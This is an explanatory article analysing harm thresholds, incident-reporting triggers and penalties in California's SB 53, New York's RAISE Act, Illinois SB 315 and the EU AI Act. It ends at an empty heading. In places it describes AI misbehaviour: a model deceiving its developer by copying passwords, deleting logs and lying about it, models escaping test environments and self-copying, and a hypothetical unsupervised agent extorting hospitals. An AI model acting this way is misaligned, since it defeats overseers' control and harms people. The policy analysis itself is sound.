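# Harm-count thresholds in frontier AI law: when developers' obligations can be enforced

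## What frontier AI laws require and where a harm count enters them

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. California enacted the first one in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted laws modelled on it. The European Union's AI Act is older and much broader, but its rules for general-purpose models partly overlap with the state laws. The three state laws define the danger they address partly by a harm count, which is an amount of harm that a legislature uses as a threshold. Their threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

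The effect of a harm count depends on where it appears in the law. The same figure of 50 can define which risks a company must plan for before any harm occurs, or it can prevent a fine, a shutdown order or a lawsuit until enough people have died.

### Which companies the laws cover

Whether a company falls under the state laws depends on how much computing power it uses to train a model and on its revenue. The definitions here come from California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue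 above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm Latham & Watkins found in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that these thresholds are materially identical in all three states.

Neither test depends on injuries. The law covers a company that exceeds both the training-compute and revenue thresholds even if its models have never harmed anyone, and it does not cover a small firm whose chatbot has injured someone. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk", and so places heavier duties on its provider.

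Computing power is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Carnegie Endowment fellows Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that efficiency gains could put risky models below the computing threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models of the time already fell below it. California's law partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition that contains the harm count.

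New York's law has a narrower reach on paper. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2025 |
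| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |

As of October 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in effect. The California dates are from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York signature date is from A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, and the amendment date is from the National Law Review. Sources differ by a day on the Illinois signature. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* gives July 6, and Latham & Watkins give July 7. They differ more significantly on when the Illinois duties start. The National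 Law Review gives January 2028 for incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets that date only for the framework and the audit. The sections on incidents and whistleblowers have no separate date, so they take effect with the Act itself on January 1, 2027.

Older descriptions of the New York law may also be out of date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment added California's revenue test, cut the maximum fines and moved enforcement to January 2027.

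### What the laws require

The central duty is to write a safety plan and follow it. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, how it secures unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that SB 53 lets the company choose its standards and methods but then requires it to follow what it has written.

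Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model no later than its release. Every report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. In addition, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A separate rule prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

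Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents", a defined list of events, to a state office. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours. California's statute puts its duty on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, although Singer and Phillips-Robins describe it as one for large developers.

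California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against employees who report dangers or violations if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rule, as Morrison Foerster points out.

Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. In California, SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required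 audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists them among the provisions that the bill's successor, SB 53, left out, along with the shutdown capability and pre-training requirements.

### Four kinds of trigger

The laws use different kinds of event to determine when these duties begin. A realised-harm trigger takes effect only after harm of a stated kind or size has occurred. Under one part of California's reporting rule, for example, a developer that loses control of a frontier model must report the event as a loss of control only if the model injures someone.

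A projected-harm trigger takes effect when harm of a stated size is foreseeable, even if no one has suffered it yet. The first version of the RAISE Act had one. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, a developer could not have released a model that it had determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If the developer's tests before release had shown that a model could help an amateur spread a lethal virus through a city, the developer would have had to withhold the model even though no one had been harmed.

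Some triggers don't depend on a count of casualties, whether predicted or actual. An incident trigger applies when a listed event occurs, such as the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, which makes the provision a realised-harm trigger with a minimum of one victim. A capability trigger makes protections mandatory when a model demonstrates in testing that it can do something dangerous. The state laws mostly leave companies to write their own capability triggers. A framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and what mitigations follow from the results. Once the developer has published a threshold with a commitment attached, crossing it creates an obligation that the state can enforce.

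The categories can overlap within one clause. SB 53 also makes it a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause doesn't require an injury, but it does require both an event (the deception) and a projection that refers back to the harm count (the increase in risk).

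### Five places for a harm count

A legislature can put a harm count into the definition of the risk, the duty to report, the penalty, the power to stop a model, or the rules on liability and immunity.

In California, New York and Illinois, the count first appears in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the count, arising in one of several listed ways. This is a projected-harm test, consistent with the purpose described by State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, whose bill became the Illinois law, of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The framework, the risk summaries, the ban on false statements and part of the whistleblower protection all refer to catastrophic risk, so the count limits what these duties cover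 but not when they begin. A danger that could seriously injure at most 30 people, with little damage to property, falls outside what the framework must address, however likely it is.

The reporting duty depends less on the harm count. One type of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes the figure of 50. Theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents if they result in a death or bodily injury, so one injured person can be enough to require a report.

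Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. None of these grounds requires a minimum number of victims. A large frontier developer with no framework on its website on January 1, 2026, was open to a penalty that day, even if its models had never hurt anyone. Some press coverage has wrongly read the law as allowing fines only after casualties pass a certain number. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, for instance, presented the fines as a punishment for companies whose conduct has already killed or injured more than 50 people or done $1 billion in damage.

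Reaching the harm threshold does not by itself lead to a penalty, either. If a frontier model contributed to 60 deaths, but its developer had published everything required, told the truth, followed its framework and reported the incident on time, the developer would owe no penalty under SB 53, though it might well face claims under other law. New York and Illinois base their penalties on the same grounds, and Illinois adds failure to obtain the audit. In all three states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones also have duties to publish and report, but do not face these penalties for violating them.

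Legislators may want to tie the power to stop a model to a harm count, because ordering a product's withdrawal is drastic enough to call for a high threshold. The release ban in the first RAISE Act used a harm count and left the developer to judge whether a model met it. None of the three state laws now contains a power to halt a model because of the danger it poses. New York and Illinois do prohibit large frontier developers from operating a model without a current disclosure statement on file, but that prohibition depends on a filing and a payment. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to the National Law Review.

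The last place a harm count could enter is liability. None of the three state laws creates a special right to sue over harm above the count, or protects developers who meet certain conditions from suits over that harm. The New York and Illinois Acts expressly state that they create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue a developer for breaking them. All three laws preserve rights and remedies under existing law, so someone injured by a model keeps any claim that law already gives them, however many others were injured.

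## How the 50-person and billion-dollar definition of catastrophic risk works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. All of the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or one of a few crimes without meaningful human supervision; or evades the control of its developer or user.

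Under the statute, a model that could help with a chemical weapon is a catastrophic risk only if the weapon could foreseeably hurt more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. Some summaries of the law miss this. Future of Privacy Forum, for example, listed the casualty figure and the three routes as alternatives, which would make any such model a catastrophic risk.

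### How likely the harm must be

The statute doesn't state a probability or define "foreseeable" or "material". Whether a developer estimates the chance of a disaster at one in 100 or one in 100,000, it has only those two words to help it judge whether the risk is likely enough to count.

The 50-person threshold applies to the harm from a single incident, not to the expected number of casualties. If a developer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its model will help someone carry out a nerve-agent attack that kills 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is one. The risk can still qualify, because the attack would kill far more than 50 people. If the developer expects a different danger to injure 40 people in each of 12 separate incidents a year, that danger doesn't qualify, even though it would injure 480 people in total, because no single incident would injure more than 50.

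The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a stricter test of likelihood. Future of Privacy Forum noted that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A harm with a one in 1,000 chance of happening is not probable, but it could be a material risk if it were large enough.

While the California bill was still in the legislature, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained in a letter that the definition had no clear and objective thresholds. It also argued that companies could face investigation over what a model might enable rather than anything it had done. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed the letter in its July analysis of the bill. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the second complaint would apply to any trigger based on projected harm, since such triggers are meant to apply before the harm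 occurs. A fixed probability would have been clearer on paper, but developers would have had to estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened.

### What counts as contributing

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must materially contribute to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the sole or main cause. These activities cover more than public release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers is storing it, so the risk that someone will steal the weights and use them for an attack can count. "Use" covers running a model internally.

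In most realistic attacks, a person also helps cause the harm. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen supplies the intent, the laboratory and the materials, and the model might supply the advice that makes a failed experiment work. The statute sets no percentage for the model's share and doesn't require that the attack would have failed without the model. A developer could reasonably take the statute's word "materially" to mean that the model made the attack much easier or much deadlier, but a court might read the word differently.

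### Counting people and property

"More than 50" means at least 51, counting deaths and serious injuries together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. The victims don't have to be in California.

The Act does not define "serious injury". Elsewhere it uses "bodily injury" for some reportable incidents and "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour disclosure rule. The omission of "physical" could mean that severe psychological injury counts toward the 50, or the drafters may simply have been inconsistent. The ambiguity hardly matters for an explosion, but it could determine whether a cyberattack on a hospital reaches the threshold, because many of the people affected would have had an operation postponed or a condition worsen, and someone would have to decide which of them suffered a serious injury.

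An incident can meet either the casualty test or the property test, but the two kinds of harm can't be combined to reach a threshold. An incident that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither test. Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen trade secrets or destroyed data could plausibly count as well as wrecked buildings. A fall in share value doesn't count, so if a cyberattack destroyed $200 million of equipment and the victim's market value then fell by $5 billion, the relevant loss would be $200 million. The Act doesn't specify how to treat lost business or the cost of medical care. An earlier draft counted damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered more of these purely financial losses, but the enacted text refers instead to damage to, or loss of, property.

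### The three routes and the exclusions

The harm count gets most of the attention, but the list of routes removes many dangers before anyone starts counting.

The weapons route is the simplest. It requires only that the model provide expert-level assistance in making or releasing the weapon, so it applies even if a person directs every step.

The route for cyberattacks and crimes is much narrower. The model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The July draft had covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about supervision. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that ordinary software can already assist in cyberattacks, and the later text dropped assistance. The later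 text also doesn't specify whose supervision matters. On a literal reading, a criminal who watches the model and approves each step provides human supervision, so the attack falls outside this route, however many people it kills. The same attack would fall within the route if the criminal started the model and left it unsupervised.

Accidents are also difficult to fit into the definition. If a model working alone in a hospital gave 60 patients the wrong dose of a drug by mistake, the same act by a human would more likely be negligence than murder or assault, and negligence is not on the list. Crimes such as murder also depend on a state of mind, and the Act has no rule for deciding what a model intended.

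The evasion-of-control route doesn't require a crime. A model that kept running after its developer tried to shut it down, and then accidentally disrupted a power grid, could qualify. The Chamber of Progress objected that this route had no technical criteria, and the enacted version still has none. An agent that ignores a user's instruction to stop may be evading control or just malfunctioning.

The Act then excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify:

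- Risk from information that a model outputs, if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot.
- Risk from lawful activity of the federal government.
- Risk from harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

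The Chamber of Commerce coalition asked for exclusions for publicly available data, federal operations and nonmaterial contribution, and the final text includes all three. It also asked the legislature to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but these largely stayed in.

The committee took the idea behind the exclusion for public information from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group recommended considering marginal risk, the danger that a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The exclusion is harder to apply when every fact is public but scattered. The committee argued that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person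 through making a new one. If those instructions exist nowhere else, they are probably not available in "substantially similar form", even if each sentence in them is.

### How the number changed from bill to bill

The casualty figure started as a phrase, became 100 and then became 50 within about a year.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million |
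| First RAISE Act, 2025 | 100 | $1 billion |
| SB 53, draft of July 8, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53, committee amendments, July 16, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 29, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The consequences attached to the figure became milder over the same period. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the parts of his veto message that the committee quoted, Newsom criticised that bill for focusing on the most expensive models and ignoring where companies use them, but did not mention the amount of harm.

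Legislators left very little explanation for either number. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason for a high number, but not for 100 in particular. The same document contains the amendment that replaces 100 with 50. The committee explained several of its other amendments at length, including a revenue test, audits and a scale of penalties, but it gave no reason for halving the casualty figure.

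A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), dated September 11, gives the new figure without explaining it and omits the earlier sentence about dire situations. The findings at the start of the Act mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but don't explain the choice of 50 people or $1 billion. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill described the risks as ones that could contribute to a "mass casualty incident", also without discussing a number. None of these documents gives a reason for choosing 50, or for choosing 100 specifically. New York's later move from 100 to 50 is easier to explain, because its 2026 amendment was meant to bring the law closer to California's.

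Halving the threshold from 100 people to 50 matters most for dangers with a natural limit. For example, the law covers a toxic gas release inside a building with 80 people in it, which the July 8 draft would have excluded. An engineered virus that could infect 60 people could usually infect many more, so it would qualify under either figure.

### The single-incident rule and an attack on hospitals

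The legislature lowered the number but also narrowed the events that a developer can add together. The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The Chamber of Commerce coalition called this wording contradictory and argued that the extra words greatly expanded the bill. By September, the legislature had removed "scheme, or course of conduct". In its September analysis, the committee explained that the bill had been narrowed in several ways, including in its definitions, to address opponents' concerns, but it didn't discuss this deletion. The coalition's objection is the most likely reason for it.

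A hypothetical attack shows the effect of the deletion. Suppose a user tells an AI agent built on a frontier model to extort money from a hospital, then leaves it to work unsupervised. The agent breaks into the hospital's network, encrypts its records and disables its equipment. Twelve patients die because their treatment is delayed, nobody else is seriously injured, and the attack causes $300 million in property damage. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed routes. But 12 deaths are fewer than the 51 deaths or serious injuries required, and $300 million is less than $1 billion, so the harm that occurred reaches neither threshold.

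Over the next few months, four other users with no connection to the first or to each other do the same thing to four other hospitals, with the same results. The total is now 60 deaths and $1.5 billion in damage, above both thresholds. This total has no effect under the single-incident rule because it comes from five separate incidents, each of which killed 12 people and caused $300 million in damage.

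The result depends on who attacked and how. The last column below uses the committee's July 16 text, which already had the figure of 50 but still included schemes and courses of conduct. All four versions of the attack end with 60 deaths and $1.5 billion in damage.

| How the five hospitals came under attack | Enacted law | July 16 text |
|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated users, five separate attacks | Below the count | Probably below, since nothing links the attacks |
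| One group, five attacks over a month | Unclear | Above the count |
| One unsupervised attack on all five at once | Above the count | Above the count |
| One attack on all five at once, with a human directing each step | Outside the listed routes, unless the model evades control | Above the count |

The attacks by one group are the difficult case because the Act doesn't define "single incident". A court could treat a planned campaign as one incident, particularly because courts must construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer would reply that the legislature removed wording from the bill that covered exactly this situation. Neither argument is clearly stronger. Similar questions would come up if one flaw in a shared software system let an agent into five hospitals on the same night, or if thousands of copies of one model acted together.

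The definition is about risk, so the single-incident rule is less restrictive than the example of past harm suggests. After the first attack, the developer knows that its model can shut down a hospital without human help and that people die when it does. It should then consider what the same model could do to a larger target. If five hospitals share a records provider, an agent that broke into the provider could disable all five in one incident, and 12 deaths at each would make 60. Once an attack of that size is foreseeable and the risk of it is material, the developer faces a catastrophic risk, even though the only attack so far killed 12 people. The same would have been true before the first attack if the developer's tests had already shown that the model could do this.

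The single-incident rule excludes dangers that are widespread but do little harm in each incident. A model might, for example, be able to break into only one outdated type of medical device, which hospitals use in such small numbers that no attack could plausibly kill more than three people. If 200 users each carried out an attack that killed three people, 600 people would die. Those deaths would not come from a catastrophic risk, because no single incident could kill more than 50 people. They would be sub-threshold harm, which the framework would not have to address.

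Whether the developer has to report any of these attacks to the state is a separate question, with its own list of triggers.

### What developers do with the definition

To decide what its framework must cover, a developer identifies the kinds of harm that its models could contribute to in one of the ways the definition lists, and that could exceed the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold in a single incident. The developer doesn't have to count victims to do this, and it then sets its own capability thresholds, which can have several tiers, for those harms.

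Companies already had thresholds of this kind before the law, and the committee's July analysis quoted two. Google had a "critical capability level" for models that could significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks, cutting an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI had a high-risk threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Both describe what a model can do, which a company can test before release, and neither includes a number of deaths. The harm count is the reason for testing those abilities and not others. For the hospital attack, a developer might set its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended hospital network with no human help, and promise extra safeguards for any model that reaches it.

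The enacted law gives companies a lot of room in setting thresholds. The July text would have required a developer to describe its thresholds "in specific detail", along with the actions it would take on reaching each one. The trade groups argued that detailed commitments would lock companies into particular safety methods when better ones came along. The enacted law instead requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" defining thresholds and applying mitigations. Two companies could start from the same model and the same figure of 50 people, set their thresholds at very different levels of ability, and both comply, provided that each published its approach and followed it.

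Nothing in the Act stops a developer from also including plans for smaller harms in the same document, but it is less clear whether the state could enforce them. The Act defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a company that broke a published promise about an attack that could injure at most 20 people might argue that the promise was never part of its framework.

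The Act's whistleblower rules, in the Labor Code, repeat the definition with the same figures but apply it to any foundation model, not only frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore be protected for reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's framework doesn't have to cover that model.

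## What makes an incident reportable

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. The Act lists four kinds of incident, and the harm required for reporting varies by kind, from none to, on the most natural reading, more than 50 casualties.

| Kind of incident | Harm needed | Link to the harm count |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights | One death or bodily injury | None |
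| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Direct |
| Loss of control of a model | One death or bodily injury | None |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | None | The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

### How much harm each kind of incident needs

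Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the theft isn't reportable until it has led to a death or a bodily injury, even a minor one. If a criminal group copies the weights of a model that can help design pathogens, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until someone uses the copy to hurt a person. The developer may never learn of that injury, because it could happen months later in another country, and the thieves have little reason to reveal which model they used. Legislators added the injury requirement late; *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists it among the bill's new amendments.

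Loss of control has the same minimum under SB 53, a death or a bodily injury. A runaway model that broke a technician's wrist would meet it, but a model that escaped from a test environment, copied itself to outside servers and hurt nobody would not. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Those escapes count as loss of control only if they met that minimum. The Act doesn't define loss of control or specify whether the developer or the user must lose it.

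The clause on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. It covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above the harm count. On a strict reading, that risk materialises only when harm on that scale occurs. But suppose a developer has identified a nerve-agent attack as a catastrophic risk, and someone uses its model to carry one out, but the wind disperses the gas and only 12 people die. On a looser reading, the clause covers those deaths because they resulted from the danger the developer foresaw. The rule that courts must construe the Act liberally supports this reading, but the definition supports the strict one because the size of the harm is part of what makes the risk catastrophic.

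The difference matters for the hypothetical hospital attack, in which an unsupervised agent followed a criminal's instructions and 12 patients died. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. The agent did what its user wanted, so probably no one lost control of it. On the strict reading, the developer would not have to report the 12 deaths to California, but would have to report the technician's broken wrist.

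Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm to people or property. It counts only if the model deceives its developer, not a user or another company. For example, a model working on its developer's code might copy passwords it has no permission to use, delete the logs of this, and tell the engineers that the logging system had failed.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the harm count still limits what is reportable. A model that falsely reports finishing routine software tests has deceived its developer, but this hardly changes the chance of a disaster that kills more than 50 people. The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an interest in concluding that the risk did not rise. A state official could disagree only after learning about the deception from another source, such as an employee.

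The clause exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If researchers test whether a model will lie to its overseers, and it does, the developer has no incident to report. It is less clear whether the exemption covers deception in a test with another purpose. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face raises this question because it began in a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Whether property damage counts

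Two papers differ on what harm the theft of model weights must cause to be reportable. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) says the theft must result in "death, bodily injury, or property damage". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause as listing only death or bodily injury.

The discrepancy arises because the Act defines "critical safety incident" twice. In the full text archived by AGORA, the definition that governs reporting is in the Business and Professions Code and requires "death or bodily injury". The definition for the whistleblower rules is in the Labor Code and adds "damage to, or loss of, property". Gomez and colleagues cite the Labor Code section, which does not govern reporting. Sidhu and colleagues use the correct wording for reporting, which matches a bill analysis from the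 California State Assembly.

Property damage after a weight theft doesn't make the theft itself reportable. If thieves used a stolen model to destroy $900 million of hospital equipment without hurting anyone, the developer would have no duty to report the theft. Damage above $1 billion could still be reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk if it arose from a single incident in one of the listed ways.

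The Labor Code's broader wording slightly changes which employees the whistleblower rules protect. An employee who worked only on the risk of property damage from stolen weights could qualify, even though the company would not have to report a theft that caused only property damage.

### Deadlines and recipients

California developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential online portal for these reports.

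Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Public reports could be valuable, since companies don't notice every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

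The Act doesn't define "discover", which makes the start of the 15 days uncertain. If an engineer sees a suspicious log on Monday and the company confirms on Friday that its model injured someone, the 15 days could plausibly start on either day. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to settle on their own definition.

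The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois have a more precise starting point, based on the developer's reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Developers there also report to a state office. If a developer confirmed an incident at noon on March 1, 2027, it would have until noon on March 4 in those two states and until March 16 in California. California may soon have the shortest deadline. In November 2026, a panel of four experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to pass a bill to make the change.

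When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an authority such as the police or a public safety agency. This rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, which limits its use as an early warning. Suppose thieves stole a model and the developer learned that they planned to use it in an attack. Because the theft had injured nobody, it would not yet be a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour rule would not apply before the attack. Deception is the one listed event that could trigger an emergency disclosure before any harm to people or property. A developer could still call the police voluntarily, and most presumably would.

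Cal OES can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. Instead, from January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. In the Act's findings, the California Legislature justifies timely reporting as a way for government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. An injury requirement fits this purpose poorly, since a dangerous capability can emerge well before it hurts anyone.

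### What New York gained and lost

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would instead have required developers to report "safety incidents". The term covered actual critical harm, meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covered events such as the theft of model weights or the failure of a developer's controls, if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report such an event even if it had injured nobody.

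The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's list. Sidhu and colleagues describe the change as a departure from a definition tied to critical-harm thresholds. That is accurate, but it could suggest that the old test was less demanding of developers. The figure of 100 was the size of the harm that had to become more likely, so the state did not have to wait for 100 victims.

The theft of model weights most clearly illustrates what New York lost. Suppose thieves take a model that, in its developer's own tests, gave a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. Under the first version, the developer might have had to report the theft within 72 hours, because people who probably had bad intentions had gained a dangerous capability without safeguards. Under the amended law, the theft becomes reportable only after it has caused a death or injury. By then the state has missed the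 period when a warning would have been most useful, for example to help police trace the thieves or to alert companies that sell laboratory materials.

New York's amended law has a simpler test for some smaller accidents. If a runaway model injures one person, the developer must report it whether or not the accident made a disaster more likely. Under the first version, the developer might have argued that the injury was a local malfunction with no bearing on the danger of 100 casualties. The amended list also explicitly mentions deception of the developer and refers to the lower threshold of 50 people. A company that operates in both states can now use one list to decide whether an event is reportable, but must still meet two deadlines.

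Uniformity has some value, but New York could have kept a broader list without much extra work for companies, since a developer that discovers its weights have been stolen will investigate anyway. A stronger argument for the amendment is that "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" is hard to apply. A developer would have had to decide within days whether, for example, a contractor's brief unauthorized access to a server had made a mass-casualty event more likely. The amendment reduced this difficulty but did not remove it, because California's deception clause requires a similar judgement.

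### The EU's serious incident

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
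- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to one person is enough for a serious incident, and the article has no list of ways the harm must come about, unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk. If the hospital attack happened in the EU, the first patient's death would meet the definition. So would a fatal overdose that an AI system gave a patient by mistake, although such an accident fits California's definition poorly no matter how many patients it kills.

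The European test is lower but vaguer. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable standard for "serious harm" to health. The fundamental-rights clause is also harder for a developer to apply than a count of 51 casualties. They say nobody can apply it until someone has identified the relevant obligations, worked out what would breach each one, and found signs of a breach that a developer could see in its own data.

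Article 73 sets reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and recruitment tools. Under a separate duty, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

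| Type of incident | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

These are deadlines for a first report. Under the Code, a company must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

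The five-day category is the largest difference from the American laws. On its face, it makes the theft of weights reportable even if nobody is injured. A company could object that the duty covers only "serious incidents", which the Act defines by harm that has already occurred, so a theft that has harmed nobody doesn't count. This objection has some merit, but it would mean the five-day category covers very little. A company that has signed the Code would be taking a risk if it did not report a theft.

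### A test of escalation rules on ten incidents

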